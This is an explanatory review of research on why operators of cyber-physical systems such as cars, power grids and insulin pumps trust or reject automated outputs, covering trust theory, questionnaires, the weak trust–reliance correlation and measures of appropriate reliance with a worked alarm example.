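# Trust in AI-supported decision making in cyber-physical systems: why operators rely on or reject automated outputs

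## What does it mean to trust an automated output in a cyber-physical system?

In a cyber-physical system, sensors, computation and physical action form a loop. Examples include partly automated cars, power grids, insulin pumps and the equipment that warns pilots of a collision. Edward Lee, in *Cyber Physical Systems* (2008), describes embedded computers that monitor and control a physical process, which in turn affects the computation. A public group convened by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) produced the *Framework for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017, NIST Special Publication 1500-201). It lists manufacturing, transport, energy and health care as fields of application, and its fuller definition adds that the functions are time-sensitive and can involve interaction with people. On its website, NIST also counted humans among the components.

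The person who trusts or rejects an output is usually an operator, someone who supervises the system or acts on its output, such as a driver, a pilot, a nurse or a grid controller. An output is anything the system gives the operator, including an alarm, a diagnosis, a recommendation or an action the system carries out itself. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have asked for decades why operators act on some outputs, ignore others and sometimes stop checking altogether. *Trust in Automation* (John Lee and See, 2004), a review of that research, opens with examples of both too much trust and too little. Pilots who trusted an autopilot did not take over even as it crashed their Airbus A320. Operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers and so undermined their potential benefits.

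### Where the operator stands in the loop

In a car that keeps its lane, a camera films the road markings, a computer estimates where the car lies between them, and a motor turns the steering slightly. The camera then captures the effect, and the cycle repeats many times a second. The driver is outside this loop, but she watches the road and has to take the wheel when the markings run out.

In a grid control room, the control loop runs partly through people. Meters at substations send in voltages, power flows and switch positions. Software combines these readings into a model of the network, works out what would happen if a line failed, and raises alarms or recommends a remedy. An operator must order many of these remedies, such as asking a power station for more output, but protective relays automatically cut off a faulty line in a fraction of a second.

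The wearer of an automated insulin pump is both the operator and the physical process being controlled. A sensor under the skin estimates glucose every few minutes, an algorithm calculates a dose, and the pump delivers it. With most of these pumps, the wearer still has to enter her meals and respond to alarms while managing the rest of her day.

These systems automate different parts of the work. Lee and See divide the work that automation can take over into four stages, following Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000): gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The grid software covers the first two and some of the third. Lane keeping covers all four, within one narrow task. The pump also covers all four for the background dose, but depends on the wearer for information about meals.

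The stage matters for trust because it determines what an operator can see of a system she is not using. She can ignore software that gathers data and still compare its readings with her own, but she cannot watch an automatic controller run a pump unless she lets it do so. Lee and See offer this as one reason why trust does not fully recover when a machine becomes more reliable, because people who switched it off never see the improvement. Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to Kaber, agree with him that such models of types and levels of automation may fail to describe how operators behave in complex systems, because more than human information processing shapes the outcome.

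### Trust as an attitude

Before 2004, researchers had defined trust in several incompatible ways. Some meant an expectation that another party will perform. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, whose 1995 definition was the most widely used, meant a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions. Others meant the behaviour that makes a person vulnerable, or the resulting state of risk. Lee and See treat trust as an attitude, a person's view that some agent will help her get what she wants when the outcome is uncertain and she is vulnerable. The agent can be a person or a machine. Under this definition, trust is not at issue if the operator does not depend on the machine for anything she wants.

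To relate trust to behaviour, they borrow a framework from the social psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. For example, a driver believes that her car has held its lane on this road all week. This and other beliefs lead her to trust the car, which is an attitude. She then intends to let it steer while she changes a dashboard setting, and finally she does so. That last step is reliance, the behaviour of acting on an output or leaving a task to the system.

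Workload, perceived risk, the effort of switching the system on and the operator's confidence in her own skill combine with trust to form her intention to use the system. Even if she intends to use it, a shortage of time or a wrong setting can stop her. Self-confidence is particularly important because an operator choosing between manual and automatic control must judge her own ability as well as the controller's. Lee and Moray found in 1994 that operators tended to choose manual control when their self-confidence was high and their trust low, and automatic control when their self-confidence was low.

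This is why Lee and See write that trust "guides, but does not completely determine" reliance. A researcher who defines trust as the act of relying will mistake the effects of workload and time pressure for effects of trust, and will miss how weak the link between trust and reliance can be.

Lee and See distinguish performance, process and purpose as bases of trust. For someone wearing an insulin pump, performance is how well the device has kept her glucose in range. Process is how the algorithm works and whether that suits her situation. Purpose is what the designers built it for, which might include keeping glucose steady overnight but not during hard exercise. A new user has no record to go on, so her trust can start from purpose. When Muir and Moray gave operators a written description of what a piece of automation was for, the operators began with a high level of this kind of trust.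 In Lee and See's account, people form trust by analogy and feeling as well as by careful reasoning. Analogy draws on the category a thing belongs to or on what colleagues say about it. Lee and See consider feeling the strongest influence on behaviour.

Trust and reliance also reinforce each other. An operator who relies on a system will trust it more if she sees it work well, while one who leaves it off learns little about it. A small difference in initial trust can therefore lead one operator towards constant use and another, equally competent, towards manual control.

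Lee and See acknowledge that trust in automation differs from trust in a person. Automation has no intentions of its own, though it embodies those of its designers, and the relationship is not symmetrical, since a person who trusts a colleague also cares how the colleague regards her. They cite an experiment by Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan (2000) in which participants ran a semi-automatic pasteurisation plant and could hand over control of a pump. Some thought they were handing it to automation and others to a fellow operator, but the same automatic controller ran the pump in both cases. Participants' sense of how trustworthy they appeared to others affected delegation to the supposed colleague but not to the machine. Trust in the partner was more closely related to delegation when participants believed the partner was a machine. The concept of trust therefore still applies to automation, but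 findings about trust between people need retesting before anyone applies them to a control room.

### How trust can fit a system or miss it

Trust is appropriate when it matches the system's capabilities, whether it is high or low. Lee and See describe this match in terms of calibration, resolution and specificity.

Calibration is the match between an operator's trust and what the system can do. Someone who relies on an insulin pump to manage every meal, when it can handle only nights and small snacks, trusts it too much (overtrust). Someone who gets up every hour to check a reliable pump trusts it too little, which Lee and See call distrust.

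Resolution is how finely trust follows differences in capability. Suppose a lane-keeping system's capability scores 95 out of 100 in clear weather and 55 in heavy rain. A driver whose trust stays at 75 in both conditions is right on average if she drives equally often in each, but she trusts the system too little in clear weather and too much in heavy rain. People seem to differ in resolution. In several studies that Lee and See cite, some participants' trust changed substantially with the automation's capability, while other participants' trust hardly changed.

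Specificity is how closely trust attaches to a particular function or moment. A grid operator whose trust has high functional specificity can trust the alarm software while doubting the demand forecast from the same package. If specificity is low, one bad forecast reduces trust in the whole package. Laboratory evidence suggests that operators can make such distinctions. In experiments by Lee and Moray and by Muir and Moray, a fault in one automatic controller did not reduce trust in similar controllers that worked independently of it. A driver's trust has temporal specificity if it falls as she enters roadworks where old and new markings cross, rather than reflecting only how the car has performed over the past year.

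The rain example uses scores for convenience. An attitude and a machine's capability have no natural common scale, so "match" remains partly a metaphor until a researcher chooses a measure for each.

Parasuraman and Riley (1997) gave the field its terms for the behaviour that results from a poor fit. Misuse is over-reliance on automation, which can lead operators to monitor it poorly or make biased decisions. Disuse is the neglect or underuse of automation, often because of false alarms. Abuse occurs when designers automate a function and managers install it without due regard for the people who must work with it, leaving operators with whatever tasks the machine doesn't do. Abuse can encourage both misuse and disuse, so designers and managers can share responsibility for an operator's mistake.

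Misuse and disuse correspond roughly to over-reliance and under-reliance. An operator over-relies when she accepts a wrong output or fails to check a system that needs checking. She under-relies when she rejects or ignores a correct output. Lee and See link overtrust with misuse and distrust with disuse, but only as tendencies, which is all they can be if trust guides behaviour without determining it. For example, an exhausted driver may let a car steer even though she does not trust it. Lee and See also acknowledge that, for clarity, they treat reliance as all-or-nothing, although automation often has many modes and people rely on it by degrees.

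### What changes away from the desk

The operator of a cyber-physical system often cannot check a doubtful output as an analyst at a desk can, by looking up the data, asking a colleague or returning to it later. The first reason is lack of time. Edward Lee points out that a program can execute perfectly and still fail the system by missing a deadline, because the physical process carries on. A person's correct judgment can also come too late, as when a driver realizes only after the car has left the road that it misread the lane. Bach, Kristiansen and colleagues (2023), in *Unpacking Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Industries*, note that people under such pressure judge by quick rules of thumb. These serve an experienced person well in a simple and familiar situation, but elsewhere they can lead to errors such as automation bias, the use of an automated output in place of one's own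 search for evidence.

Failures in cyber-physical systems can also cause physical harm. Bach and colleagues define safety-critical industries as those where a failure may cost lives, injure people seriously, or damage the environment or property. An operator often cannot undo such an outcome the way she could delete a bad paragraph. For example, she cannot take back insulin that is already under the skin. In this setting, the vulnerability in Lee and See's definition of trust includes exposure to physical harm.

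Some failures also give no sign. When a camera mistakes a tar seam for a lane marking, the dashboard may look normal. According to Lee and See, the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* drifted off course for 24 hours after its automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the crew did not intervene before it ran aground. Automation can also remove informal signs of how a process is running. A boiler operator interviewed by the social scientist Zuboff used to judge the fire by its colour and the boiler by its sound, and felt uneasy once computerisation had moved him away from both. An operator who sees the process only through the system's own display has little to check the system against.

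The last difference is that the operator tends to get control back at a difficult moment, when the automation has reached its limits, and she may not have done the task by hand for hours or months. Lee and See describe a flight simulation by Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) in which participants handled tracking and fuel management while an automated system monitored the engines. In one condition, participants took over the engine monitoring for ten minutes. Afterwards they detected substantially more automation failures than participants who had left the system on throughout. The experiment did not measure manual skill, but it suggests that attention also suffers from disuse and that a short spell of manual work can restore some of it. The underlying problem is usually called complacency, which means checking a process less often than its failure rate and the stakes require.

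### Trust and trustworthiness

Trustworthiness is how well the system actually performs, regardless of what people think of it. NIST treats it as a property of the system that includes security, privacy, safety, reliability and resilience, and lists human concerns separately. People's trust in a system can stay the same when engineers make it more trustworthy, or rise because of a persuasive display when the system has not improved at all.

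The literature on cyber-physical systems does not always distinguish trust from trustworthiness. Mhapsekar, Umrani and colleagues (2024), in *Building Trust in AI-Driven Decision Making for Cyber-Physical Systems (CPS)*, review applications in farming, autonomous systems and health care. They treat trust mainly as a result of good engineering, in which the model is explainable, the system is secure and transparent, and the data are protected. Their example of an absence of trust is a self-driving vehicle that fails to detect a pedestrian. That failure makes the vehicle untrustworthy, but the driver may still trust it completely, which puts the pedestrian in more danger.

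The review by Mhapsekar and colleagues contains no data on operators and no survey, experiment or measure of trust. Judging by the titles, none of its 43 references is a study of operators' trust. They say that distrust of deep learning has held back its use in testing milk quality, and that health-care providers may ignore the advice of an opaque system. Both claims are plausible, but they present no evidence from people to support them. However, their paper is a short review of technology, and it does list the question of trust between humans and autonomous systems among the unsolved challenges.

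The step from explanation to trust especially needs evidence, because an explanation that makes a correct diagnosis convincing might do the same for an incorrect one. Bach and colleagues include undue faith in explanations among the mechanisms of over-reliance. Their review covered studies of people using AI in safety-critical work, in which researchers most often assessed the interaction through subjective measures, such as users' perceptions, trust and attitudes.

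## How is trust measured, and does it predict reliance?

Trust is an attitude, so researchers cannot observe it directly. They infer it from operators' answers to questionnaires, logs of what operators do with the system's outputs, or readings from their eyes, skin and heart. None of these approaches has a standard method. *How to Evaluate Trust in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (Vereschak, Bailly and Caramiaux, 2021) surveyed 83 papers and found no standard task, procedure or questionnaire. *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (Benk, Kerstan and colleagues, 2023) collected 1,156 empirical articles and describes a fragmented field that is still mostly exploratory. Two studies of "trust" may therefore have measured quite different things.

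### Questionnaires

The most widely used questionnaire is the one that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000. It has 12 statements about a particular system, such as "The system is deceptive" and "I am confident in the system", which respondents rate from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely). Researchers usually reverse the scores for the distrustful statements and average all 12 into a single number.

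Jian, Bisantz and colleagues developed the statements in *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems* (1998), starting with 138 words from older questionnaires, dictionaries and thesauri. Seven graduate students of English or linguistics judged which words related to trust, and the team added more from the students' written descriptions of trust. The team then asked 120 people at a university how closely each of the resulting 96 words related to trust or distrust. Some considered trust in automated systems, some trust in other people, and some trust in general. Finally, participants judged how similar pairs of words were. The team sorted the words into clusters and turned 12 clusters into the 12 statements.

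Jian and colleagues found that words rated high for trust were rated low for distrust, almost without exception. For automated systems, the correlation between the two sets of ratings was -.95, where -1 is a perfect inverse relationship and 0 is no relationship. They concluded that trust and distrust are opposites. However, the study measured what words mean to people at a university, and the participants did not supervise a machine as part of it.

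Expert reviewers for the HRI Scale Database, an online catalogue of questionnaires at George Mason University, object to several steps in the scale's development. Participants judged words, but the finished scale consists of statements, and the paper doesn't report how the words became statements or make clear whether anyone tested the statements. The reviewers also call the statistical analysis non-standard and note that the clusters on which the items are based seem to match those for trust between people, which would be a problem for a scale of trust in machines.

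McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025) later tested the statements in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*. They found that answers to most of the distrustful statements formed one group and answers to the trusting statements formed another. Spain and colleagues (2008) and Perrig and colleagues (2023) had already found much the same. This could mean that distrust is partly a separate attitude. Someone who wears an insulin pump, for example, might be confident in its dosing and still suspect the company of hiding faults. It could also mean only that people answer negatively worded statements differently. Either way, averaging all the answers into one score loses some of what respondents reported.

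The average score may also be too high. Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues (2019), in *Positive bias in the ‘Trust in Automated Systems Survey’?*, found that scores on the original scale lean towards the positive, and counted at least 100 reports that had used it unaltered. The order of the statements may be one cause. The statements about distrust come first, and people who have just disagreed that a machine is deceptive may feel obliged to rate it well on the rest. This bias matters little when researchers compare two groups who filled in the same form, but it matters more when they treat the score as an absolute level of trust, for instance by taking 5.5 out of 7 as evidence that drivers trust a car too much.

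Newer questionnaires are meant to separate things that the Jian scale mixes. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) describes two. The Trust of Automated Systems Test (TOAST) separately measures how well users think they understand a system and how well they think it performs. The Trust in AI Scale covers dimensions such as ability, integrity, transparency and vigilance under a general trust score.

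Körber's 2019 questionnaire is broader still. The HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation (TiA)* (2025) lists its 19 items, which include "The system works reliably", "The system state was always clear to me" and "The developers are trustworthy". These come close to Lee and See's three bases of trust (performance, process and purpose). But the list also includes "I already know similar systems", which could be true of someone who trusts none of them. Many researchers write their own questions instead of using these scales, often just one question, which makes their results hard to compare with other studies.

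McGrath and colleagues offer a thorough defence of the Jian scale. In each of two studies, 270 Americans read a short story about an AI system, such as a self-driving car or a virtual assistant. The first study varied how well the system performed, and the second varied its integrity. For every system, trust scores differed between the good and bad versions by at least 1.5 standard deviations, a very large gap. In the first study, a statistical model that included the trust score explained more than 70% of the variation in people's intention to use the system, and the trust score was its only significant predictor. The team also cut the scale from 12 items to three. The short version predicted intentions similarly and suits experiments that need repeated ratings, since a driver in a simulator can't answer 12 questions every few minutes.

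In those two studies, however, participants only imagined a situation, rated the system, and then rated statements such as "I would follow the system's recommendation," so neither study observed whether people followed a real recommendation. Two sets of ratings given minutes apart about the same story tend to agree, if only because people like to be consistent. Participants also faced no danger. Vereschak and colleagues found the same weakness in many laboratory experiments, where participants have little or nothing to lose if the system is wrong. Trust in Lee and See's sense requires vulnerability, so the questionnaire may be measuring something closer to confidence.

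It is also unclear how well respondents distinguish trust from related ideas. Ventura and colleagues showed 418 people in the UK 15 AI assessments of skin lesions each. Participants rated their trust in each assessment and its trustworthiness, and estimated its accuracy. They had great difficulty telling the three apart. When people are asked how much they trust a single output, they may be answering how likely they think it is to be right, which is useful to know but narrower than trust as the theory describes it. The researchers could compare these ratings with the AI's actual performance on the cases each person saw, which a questionnaire alone does not allow.

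### What operators do

Other researchers watch operators' behaviour instead of asking them about trust. If operators can switch the automation on and off, researchers record how often or how long they use it. If the automation gives advice, researchers count how often operators agree with it. With alarms, they can separate compliance (acting as if there is a problem when the alarm sounds) from reliance on silence (acting as if all is well when it doesn't). In studies of automated vehicles, they can also record how long and how hard the driver presses the brake.

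Agreement is hard to interpret because an operator may agree with an output that had no influence on her. A grid controller who has already decided to reduce the load on a line will "accept" a recommendation to do so. To avoid this problem, some experimenters ask for a decision first, then show the system's advice and count how often people who disagreed with it change their minds. This switch ratio isolates the influence of the advice, but only three papers in the survey by Vereschak and colleagues used it. Asking for a decision first also changes the task. An operator with four seconds to act has no time to decide before seeing the system's advice, so the measure suits studies of radiologists better than studies of pilots.

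A low rate of agreement might mean that the operator distrusts good advice or that she recognised bad advice. Distinguishing appropriate from inappropriate reliance requires separate measures. Measuring trust poses a more basic problem because, as Benk and colleagues point out, people can rely on a system they trust little or not at all. Many researchers still label such reliance trust.

### Eyes, skin and heart

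Researchers are interested in bodily signals as measures of trust because people can't easily adjust them to please an experimenter. The usual reasoning is that a person who distrusts a machine she depends on should be tense. Tension makes the skin sweat, which raises its electrical conductance, and it reduces the natural variation in the time between heartbeats. Each of these links is weak, and a driver's skin conductance may also rise because a lorry has cut in or because she is late. Vereschak and colleagues found only two papers using heart-rate variability and two using skin conductance, and none showed a relationship with trust. They consider recordings of brain activity more promising, but the two papers that used them either did not explore the data deeply or used the data mainly to build a preliminary model.

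The reasoning for measuring gaze is more direct, since an operator who trusts an automated process should feel less need to look at it. *A Meta-Analytic Approach to Investigating the Relationship Between Human-Automation Trust and Attention* (Sato, Inman and colleagues, 2023), a NASA conference paper, combined three experiments that included an automated monitoring task. Participants who reported more trust in the automation's performance looked at the automated task less. There was no such relationship for trust in the automation's process or purpose. Gaze may therefore reveal little about a new user's trust when it is based on what she has heard a device is for.

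Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, a doctoral dissertation at Colorado State University, gathered earlier correlations between trust ratings and monitoring. They averaged -.14, or -.31 without a study by Pak and colleagues in which participants could seek extra information before accepting or rejecting advice. In that study, people who trusted the aid more also checked more (a correlation of .35). The reason for excluding it is sensible, since clicking, reading and thinking take far more effort than a glance. But the -.31 is an unweighted average of three correlations from two studies, one with 35 people and one with six. Weighting the correlations by sample size gives about -.27.

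Patton suggests that monitoring may be the best behavioural measure of trust, although a correlation of -.31 means that trust accounts for only about 10% of the variation in monitoring. Monitoring also depends on workload, because busy people have less attention to spare. In an experiment by Zhang and Yang (2017), participants spent less time looking at the automated task as their workload rose, while their trust stayed the same. Karpinsky and colleagues (2018) found that people looked less under a higher workload even though their trust had fallen, so an observer with only the gaze recordings would have concluded that trust had risen.

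### Do people who trust a system more rely on it more?

To measure how far trust guides reliance, Patton collected published studies that had both a trust questionnaire and a record of use, compliance or reliance, which the dissertation groups together as "dependence". The average correlation was .15, and individual results ranged from -.23 to .71. Squaring the average shows that differences in trust accounted for about 2% of the differences in dependence. The dissertation's discussion gives the average as .13, but the discrepancy is too small to matter.

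The average combines 25 very uneven correlations from about ten papers. Five are from work by Chien and colleagues, with samples of up to 360. Muir and Moray's 1996 experiments had only six people in each correlation. One of those correlations is the .71, and another is -.16. With six people, the 95% interval for a correlation of .71 runs from about -.24 to .97, which is compatible with anything from a weak inverse relationship to an almost perfect positive one. In three correlations from Lee and Moray's 1992 study, each based on 18 people, the more trusting participants used the automation slightly less.

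Patton describes the .15 as a weighted average, but it matches the unweighted mean of the listed values. Weighting them by sample size gives about .17, so the small studies don't explain the low figure. Selective reporting may even inflate it. Wiczorek and Meyer (2019) published a significant correlation between trust and reliance on silence, but gave no figure for the non-significant one between trust and compliance. Trust can also relate to these two behaviours in opposite directions. In one sample of 98 people, Huegli and colleagues (2022) found that trust correlated weakly with less compliance (-.22 and -.03) and more reliance on silence (.20 and .13), so a measure combining the two could show no correlation with trust.

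These are correlations across people. Each participant contributes a trust score and a reliance score, so the correlation shows whether more trusting participants relied more, but not how one person's reliance changes when their trust changes. Suppose an operator's trust in an automatic controller rises from 3 to 5 on a 7-point scale after a good week, and she goes from using it 60% of the time to 80%. Her colleague's trust rises from 5 to 7, and his use from 40% to 60%. Both use the controller more as their trust rises, but he trusts it more than she does and uses it less, both at the start and at the end of the week.

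The true correlation across people could well be stronger than .15. Participants in the same condition all use the same machine, so their trust may vary little. Part of the variation in their ratings also comes from how they use the scale, since one person may give a 5 where another with the same level of trust gives a 6. And a single rating at the end of a session doesn't capture how trust changed during it.

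Even so, a figure this low is too weak to justify substituting one measure for the other. A manager who gave a trust questionnaire to fifty control-room operators could not tell from the scores which of them would rely too heavily on the alarm software. An experimenter who counts accepted recommendations also cannot report that count as a measure of trust.

Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, again found a low average correlation between trust and reliance across people. In experiments that varied the automation's reliability, higher reliability increased trust ratings twice as fast as it increased reliance. The direction of this difference deserves more weight than the exact factor, which depends on how ratings and behaviour are put on a common scale. An engineer who makes a collision warning more reliable may see a clear gain in drivers' trust ratings,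 but should expect a smaller change in what drivers do when the warning sounds.

### Where else reliance comes from

Trust and reliance move in the same direction when the system changes, which is a good reason to keep trust as an explanation for reliance despite the low correlation between them. In the experiments that Patton reviewed, both rose and fell with the system's reliability. In one of these, by Bowden and colleagues (2021), this happened when researchers changed how reliable people believed the automation to be, rather than how reliable it was. Studies by Chancey and colleagues (2015 and 2017) and Hussein and colleagues (2020) found that trust mediates the effect of reliability on reliance, meaning that a more reliable system produced more trust, and trust in turn accounted for some of the extra reliance.

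This is compatible with a correlation of .15, because a more reliable system can raise everyone's trust and reliance while differences between people come mainly from other things. But the mediation results are limited by the fact that experimenters controlled reliability and only measured trust. Something else that improves along with reliability could be increasing reliance, with trust rising at the same time but not causing the increase. One candidate is a person's estimate of how often the machine is right, which participants in the skin-lesion experiment could hardly separate from trust.

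The best-known alternative to trust as a predictor of reliance is the operator's confidence in her own skill, which Lee and Moray (1994) linked to the choice of manual control. Riley (1995) also found that self-confidence influenced the use of automation, but people's actual accuracy at the manual task did not correlate with how much they used it. So an operator may leave a good controller off because she overestimates her own skill, and information about the controller alone won't correct that.

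Patton then ran three experiments on people who could choose whether to use an automated aid. In the first, participants managed a simulated warehouse, and those with higher trust and lower self-confidence used the automation more. Making the task harder didn't affect use, but it didn't change their self-confidence either. In the second, participants looked for hostile ships at four levels of difficulty, and their use of the aid differed between the easiest and hardest levels. In the third, use depended on how heavy participants felt their workload was and on changes in the gap between their trust and their self-confidence. Trust seems to matter more when researchers compare it with operators' confidence in doing the job themselves.

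A heavy workload can also produce reliance without trust, because an overloaded operator may hand a task to a machine she doubts. Most of the studies that Patton cites found that people rely more on automation as tasks become harder, though a few found the opposite. How workload alters the link between trust and reliance is less clear. Chien and colleagues (2019) found that people trusted and complied with automation more under a heavy load, but relied most on its silence under a light one.

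In a 2015 review, Hoff and Bashir proposed that trust and reliance are less closely related when people have little freedom to decide, or can't judge how much the automation is helping. If a hospital requires nurses to respond to every pump alarm, for example, the log will show full compliance whether or not they trust the pump. Trust can still be worth measuring when it doesn't predict use. Patton argues that operators who must use a system they distrust may suffer more stress, and may monitor it so closely that they neglect their other tasks.

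### When higher trust counts as success

Suppose designers add a reassuring display to an infusion pump, and nurses' trust ratings rise by a point. The display has not improved any decisions if the nurses override exactly the same doses as before, and it has done harm if they stop overriding incorrect ones. A researcher who measured only trust would see the same ratings in both cases and report a success.

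*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 empirical studies, of which 57 explicitly measured trust. Of those 57, 41 used self-report, 19 used interviews or other qualitative methods, and 17 observed behaviour such as overriding the AI. Only six used calibration measures, such as checking reliance against a correct answer. Some studies used several methods. Increased trust, confidence or willingness to adopt the system was reported in 28 of the 57. Strong and colleagues warn against reading such increases as evidence of well-calibrated reliance. They recommend that researchers combine trust ratings with observed behaviour and a record of whether the AI was right.

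Asking people whether their trust is calibrated does not show whether it is. Rehman (2026), in *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems*, surveyed 342 AI users in South Korea, each of whom had one familiar system in mind. The survey measured calibration with statements about whether respondents' trust matched the system's performance and whether they could judge when to trust it. People who trusted their system more also tended to feel better calibrated, with a correlation of .63. Rehman did not record which kind of system each person had chosen or how well it worked.

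Actual calibration need not rise steadily with trust, because someone who completely trusts a bad system is very badly calibrated. Rehman says that the survey measured perceived calibration, and acknowledges that people who trust a system may simply feel confident in their trust, even when it is excessive. Reliance in this survey was also self-reported, and it correlated with trust at .42, compared with the .15 that Patton found for observed behaviour. The comparison is rough because the people and systems differ, but the higher figure is consistent with the strong link that McGrath and colleagues found between trust scores and stated intentions, which were also both measured in one questionnaire.

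## How can one tell whether an operator relied appropriately?

Appropriate reliance means telling correct outputs from wrong ones, case by case, and following only the correct ones. Suppose the software in a grid control room judges whether each of 100 alarms reports a real fault. The operator records her judgement, then sees the software's, and then decides. The software is right in 80 cases, and her first judgement is right in 70. Both are right in 60 cases, only the software is right in 20, only the operator is right in 10, and both give the same wrong answer in 10. They therefore disagree in 30 cases.

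When she and the software agree, she keeps her answer. In the 20 cases where only the software is right, she switches to its answer 15 times. In the 10 cases where only she is right, she keeps her answer 4 times and switches 6 times. She ends with 60 + 15 + 4 = 79 correct decisions.

### Agreement, switching and accuracy

Her final decision matches the software's in 91 of the 100 cases, and she switches in 21 of the 30 disagreements, or 70%. Neither figure is a good measure of her judgement, because two colleagues could share both figures with her and still perform very differently. One who switched in all 20 cases where the software was right, and in only one of the other 10, would make 89 correct decisions. Another who switched in 11 of the 20 and in all of the other 10 would make only 71.

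Final accuracy at least depends on who was right, but operators can score 79 in different ways. One might switch in 10 of the 20 cases and hold firm in 9 of the other 10, so she needs a reason to take the software more seriously. Another might switch in 19 of the 20 and never hold firm, so she needs to question the software more. Someone who copied the software every time without looking at the alarms would score 80, higher than every operator except the one who scored 89.

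*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments that tried to measure appropriate reliance from behaviour. Sixteen reported decision accuracy, eight agreement and eight switching. The review also compares three views of what a better measure should count.

### Three ways to sort the same decisions

The operator's first answer, the software's output and her final answer can each be right or wrong, which gives eight patterns. For each pattern, the table shows how many of the 100 alarms fall into it and the label it has under each view.

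| First answer | Output | Final answer | Cases | Traditional view | Appropriateness view | Dominance view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | wrong | wrong | 10 | over-reliance | not counted | detrimental reliance |
| wrong | wrong | right | 0 | appropriate | not counted | beneficial under-reliance |
| wrong | right | wrong | 5 | under-reliance | incorrect self-reliance | detrimental self-reliance |
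| wrong | right | right | 15 | appropriate | correct AI reliance | beneficial over-reliance |
| right | wrong | wrong | 6 | over-reliance | incorrect AI reliance | detrimental over-reliance |
| right | wrong | right | 4 | appropriate | correct self-reliance | beneficial self-reliance |
| right | right | wrong | 0 | under-reliance | not counted | detrimental under-reliance |
| right | right | right | 60 | appropriate | not counted | beneficial reliance |

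The traditional view looks only at the output and the final decision:

Over-reliance rate = wrong outputs accepted ÷ all wrong outputs = 16 ÷ 20 = 80%

Under-reliance rate = correct outputs rejected ÷ all correct outputs = 5 ÷ 80 = 6%

The 80% is misleading because in 10 of those 16 cases the operator had already made the same mistake without help. Raees and Papangelis define over-reliance more narrowly, as the number of correct first answers the operator gives up divided by the number of all disagreements, which gives 6 ÷ 30, or 20%. Their formula for under-reliance has the same denominator and gives 5 ÷ 30, or 17%. The operator's over-reliance rate is 80% or 20% depending on the formula, so rates from two studies are comparable only if both used the same denominator.

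The appropriateness view comes from Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*. They leave out every case in which the person and the AI agreed at the start, because nobody can tell whom the person was relying on. Two ratios describe the rest:

Relative AI reliance = wrong first answers changed to the correct output ÷ wrong first answers that met a correct output = 15 ÷ 20 = 0.75

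Relative self-reliance = right first answers kept ÷ right first answers that met a wrong output = 4 ÷ 10 = 0.40

A perfect operator would score 1 on both. Someone who switched at random in 70% of disagreements would score about 0.70 and 0.30. The two scores of anyone who switches without regard to who is right add up to about 1. The grid operator's scores add up to 1.15, so she is only a little better than chance at choosing when to switch.

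Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 people to spot fake hotel reviews with the help of an AI, and chose the reviews so that half of the AI's advice was wrong. Without explanations, relative AI reliance was 29.59% and relative self-reliance was 71.87%. They read the second figure as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. But people adopted correct advice in about 30% of the relevant cases and wrong advice in about 28%, so they mostly stuck to their first answer and hardly distinguished between the two. When the AI also highlighted the words behind its classification, people adopted correct advice in 39% of cases and wrong advice in 31%, a wider but still small gap.

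Reporting only one of the ratios can hide a trade-off. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples were associated with higher relative AI reliance than explanations based on features alone, but with lower relative self-reliance than no explanation. A combined score can also mislead, because when a system is usually right, people can improve their score just by following it more. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons, yet participants became no better at telling correct advice from incorrect.

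The dominance view concerns how the technology affected the person's decision. Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues (2023), in *AI Shall Have No Dominion*, divide this effect into a harmful part, automation bias, and a helpful part, which they call algorithm appreciation. In the grid example, the software led the operator to correct 15 wrong answers and abandon 6 right ones, a net gain of 9. The labels can be confusing, since "beneficial over-reliance" means rightly changing one's mind. But this view keeps all eight patterns, including the rare ones where a person abandons a right answer that the system had just confirmed.

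Influence can also be partial, as when an operator moves an estimate towards the advice without adopting it. Researchers measure this by the weight of advice:

Weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

If a doctor first puts the risk that a mole is malignant at 40%, the system's estimate is 80% and she moves to 50%, the weight she gave the advice is 10 ÷ 40, or 0.25. Like agreement, this measures how far the advice moved her, but not whether she was wise to move. *Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026) found that measures of influence revealed differences that agreement scores missed. Influence was strongest in decisions about X-rays, while people reading MRI scans stuck strongly to their first judgement.

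Professionals can be as reluctant to switch to an AI's answer as the readers of hotel reviews. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025) had 223 dermatologists each judge 24 skin lesions before and after seeing advice, and sorted the 5,352 decisions into the eight patterns. The researchers made the advice correct in 19 of the 24 cases and told participants that it was about 80% accurate. When the advice was correct, the dermatologists corrected only 139 of their 1,384 wrong initial answers, a relative AI reliance of 10%. When the advice was wrong, they kept 487 of their 569 correct initial answers, a relative self-reliance of 86%. Their accuracy rose by about one point, to 65%, whereas always following the advice would have given 79%.

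These two ratios add up to slightly less than 1, which would suggest that the dermatologists followed wrong advice more readily than correct advice. The scoring may explain some of this. Participants answered on a scale from 0 (benign) to 100 (malignant), and Küper and colleagues counted answers in the middle of the scale as wrong. For a malignant lesion, a participant who first answered 30 had to move up 31 points to be counted as correct, while one who first answered 70 had to move down only 10 to be counted as wrong. Measured by weight of advice, the dermatologists relied slightly more on correct advice.

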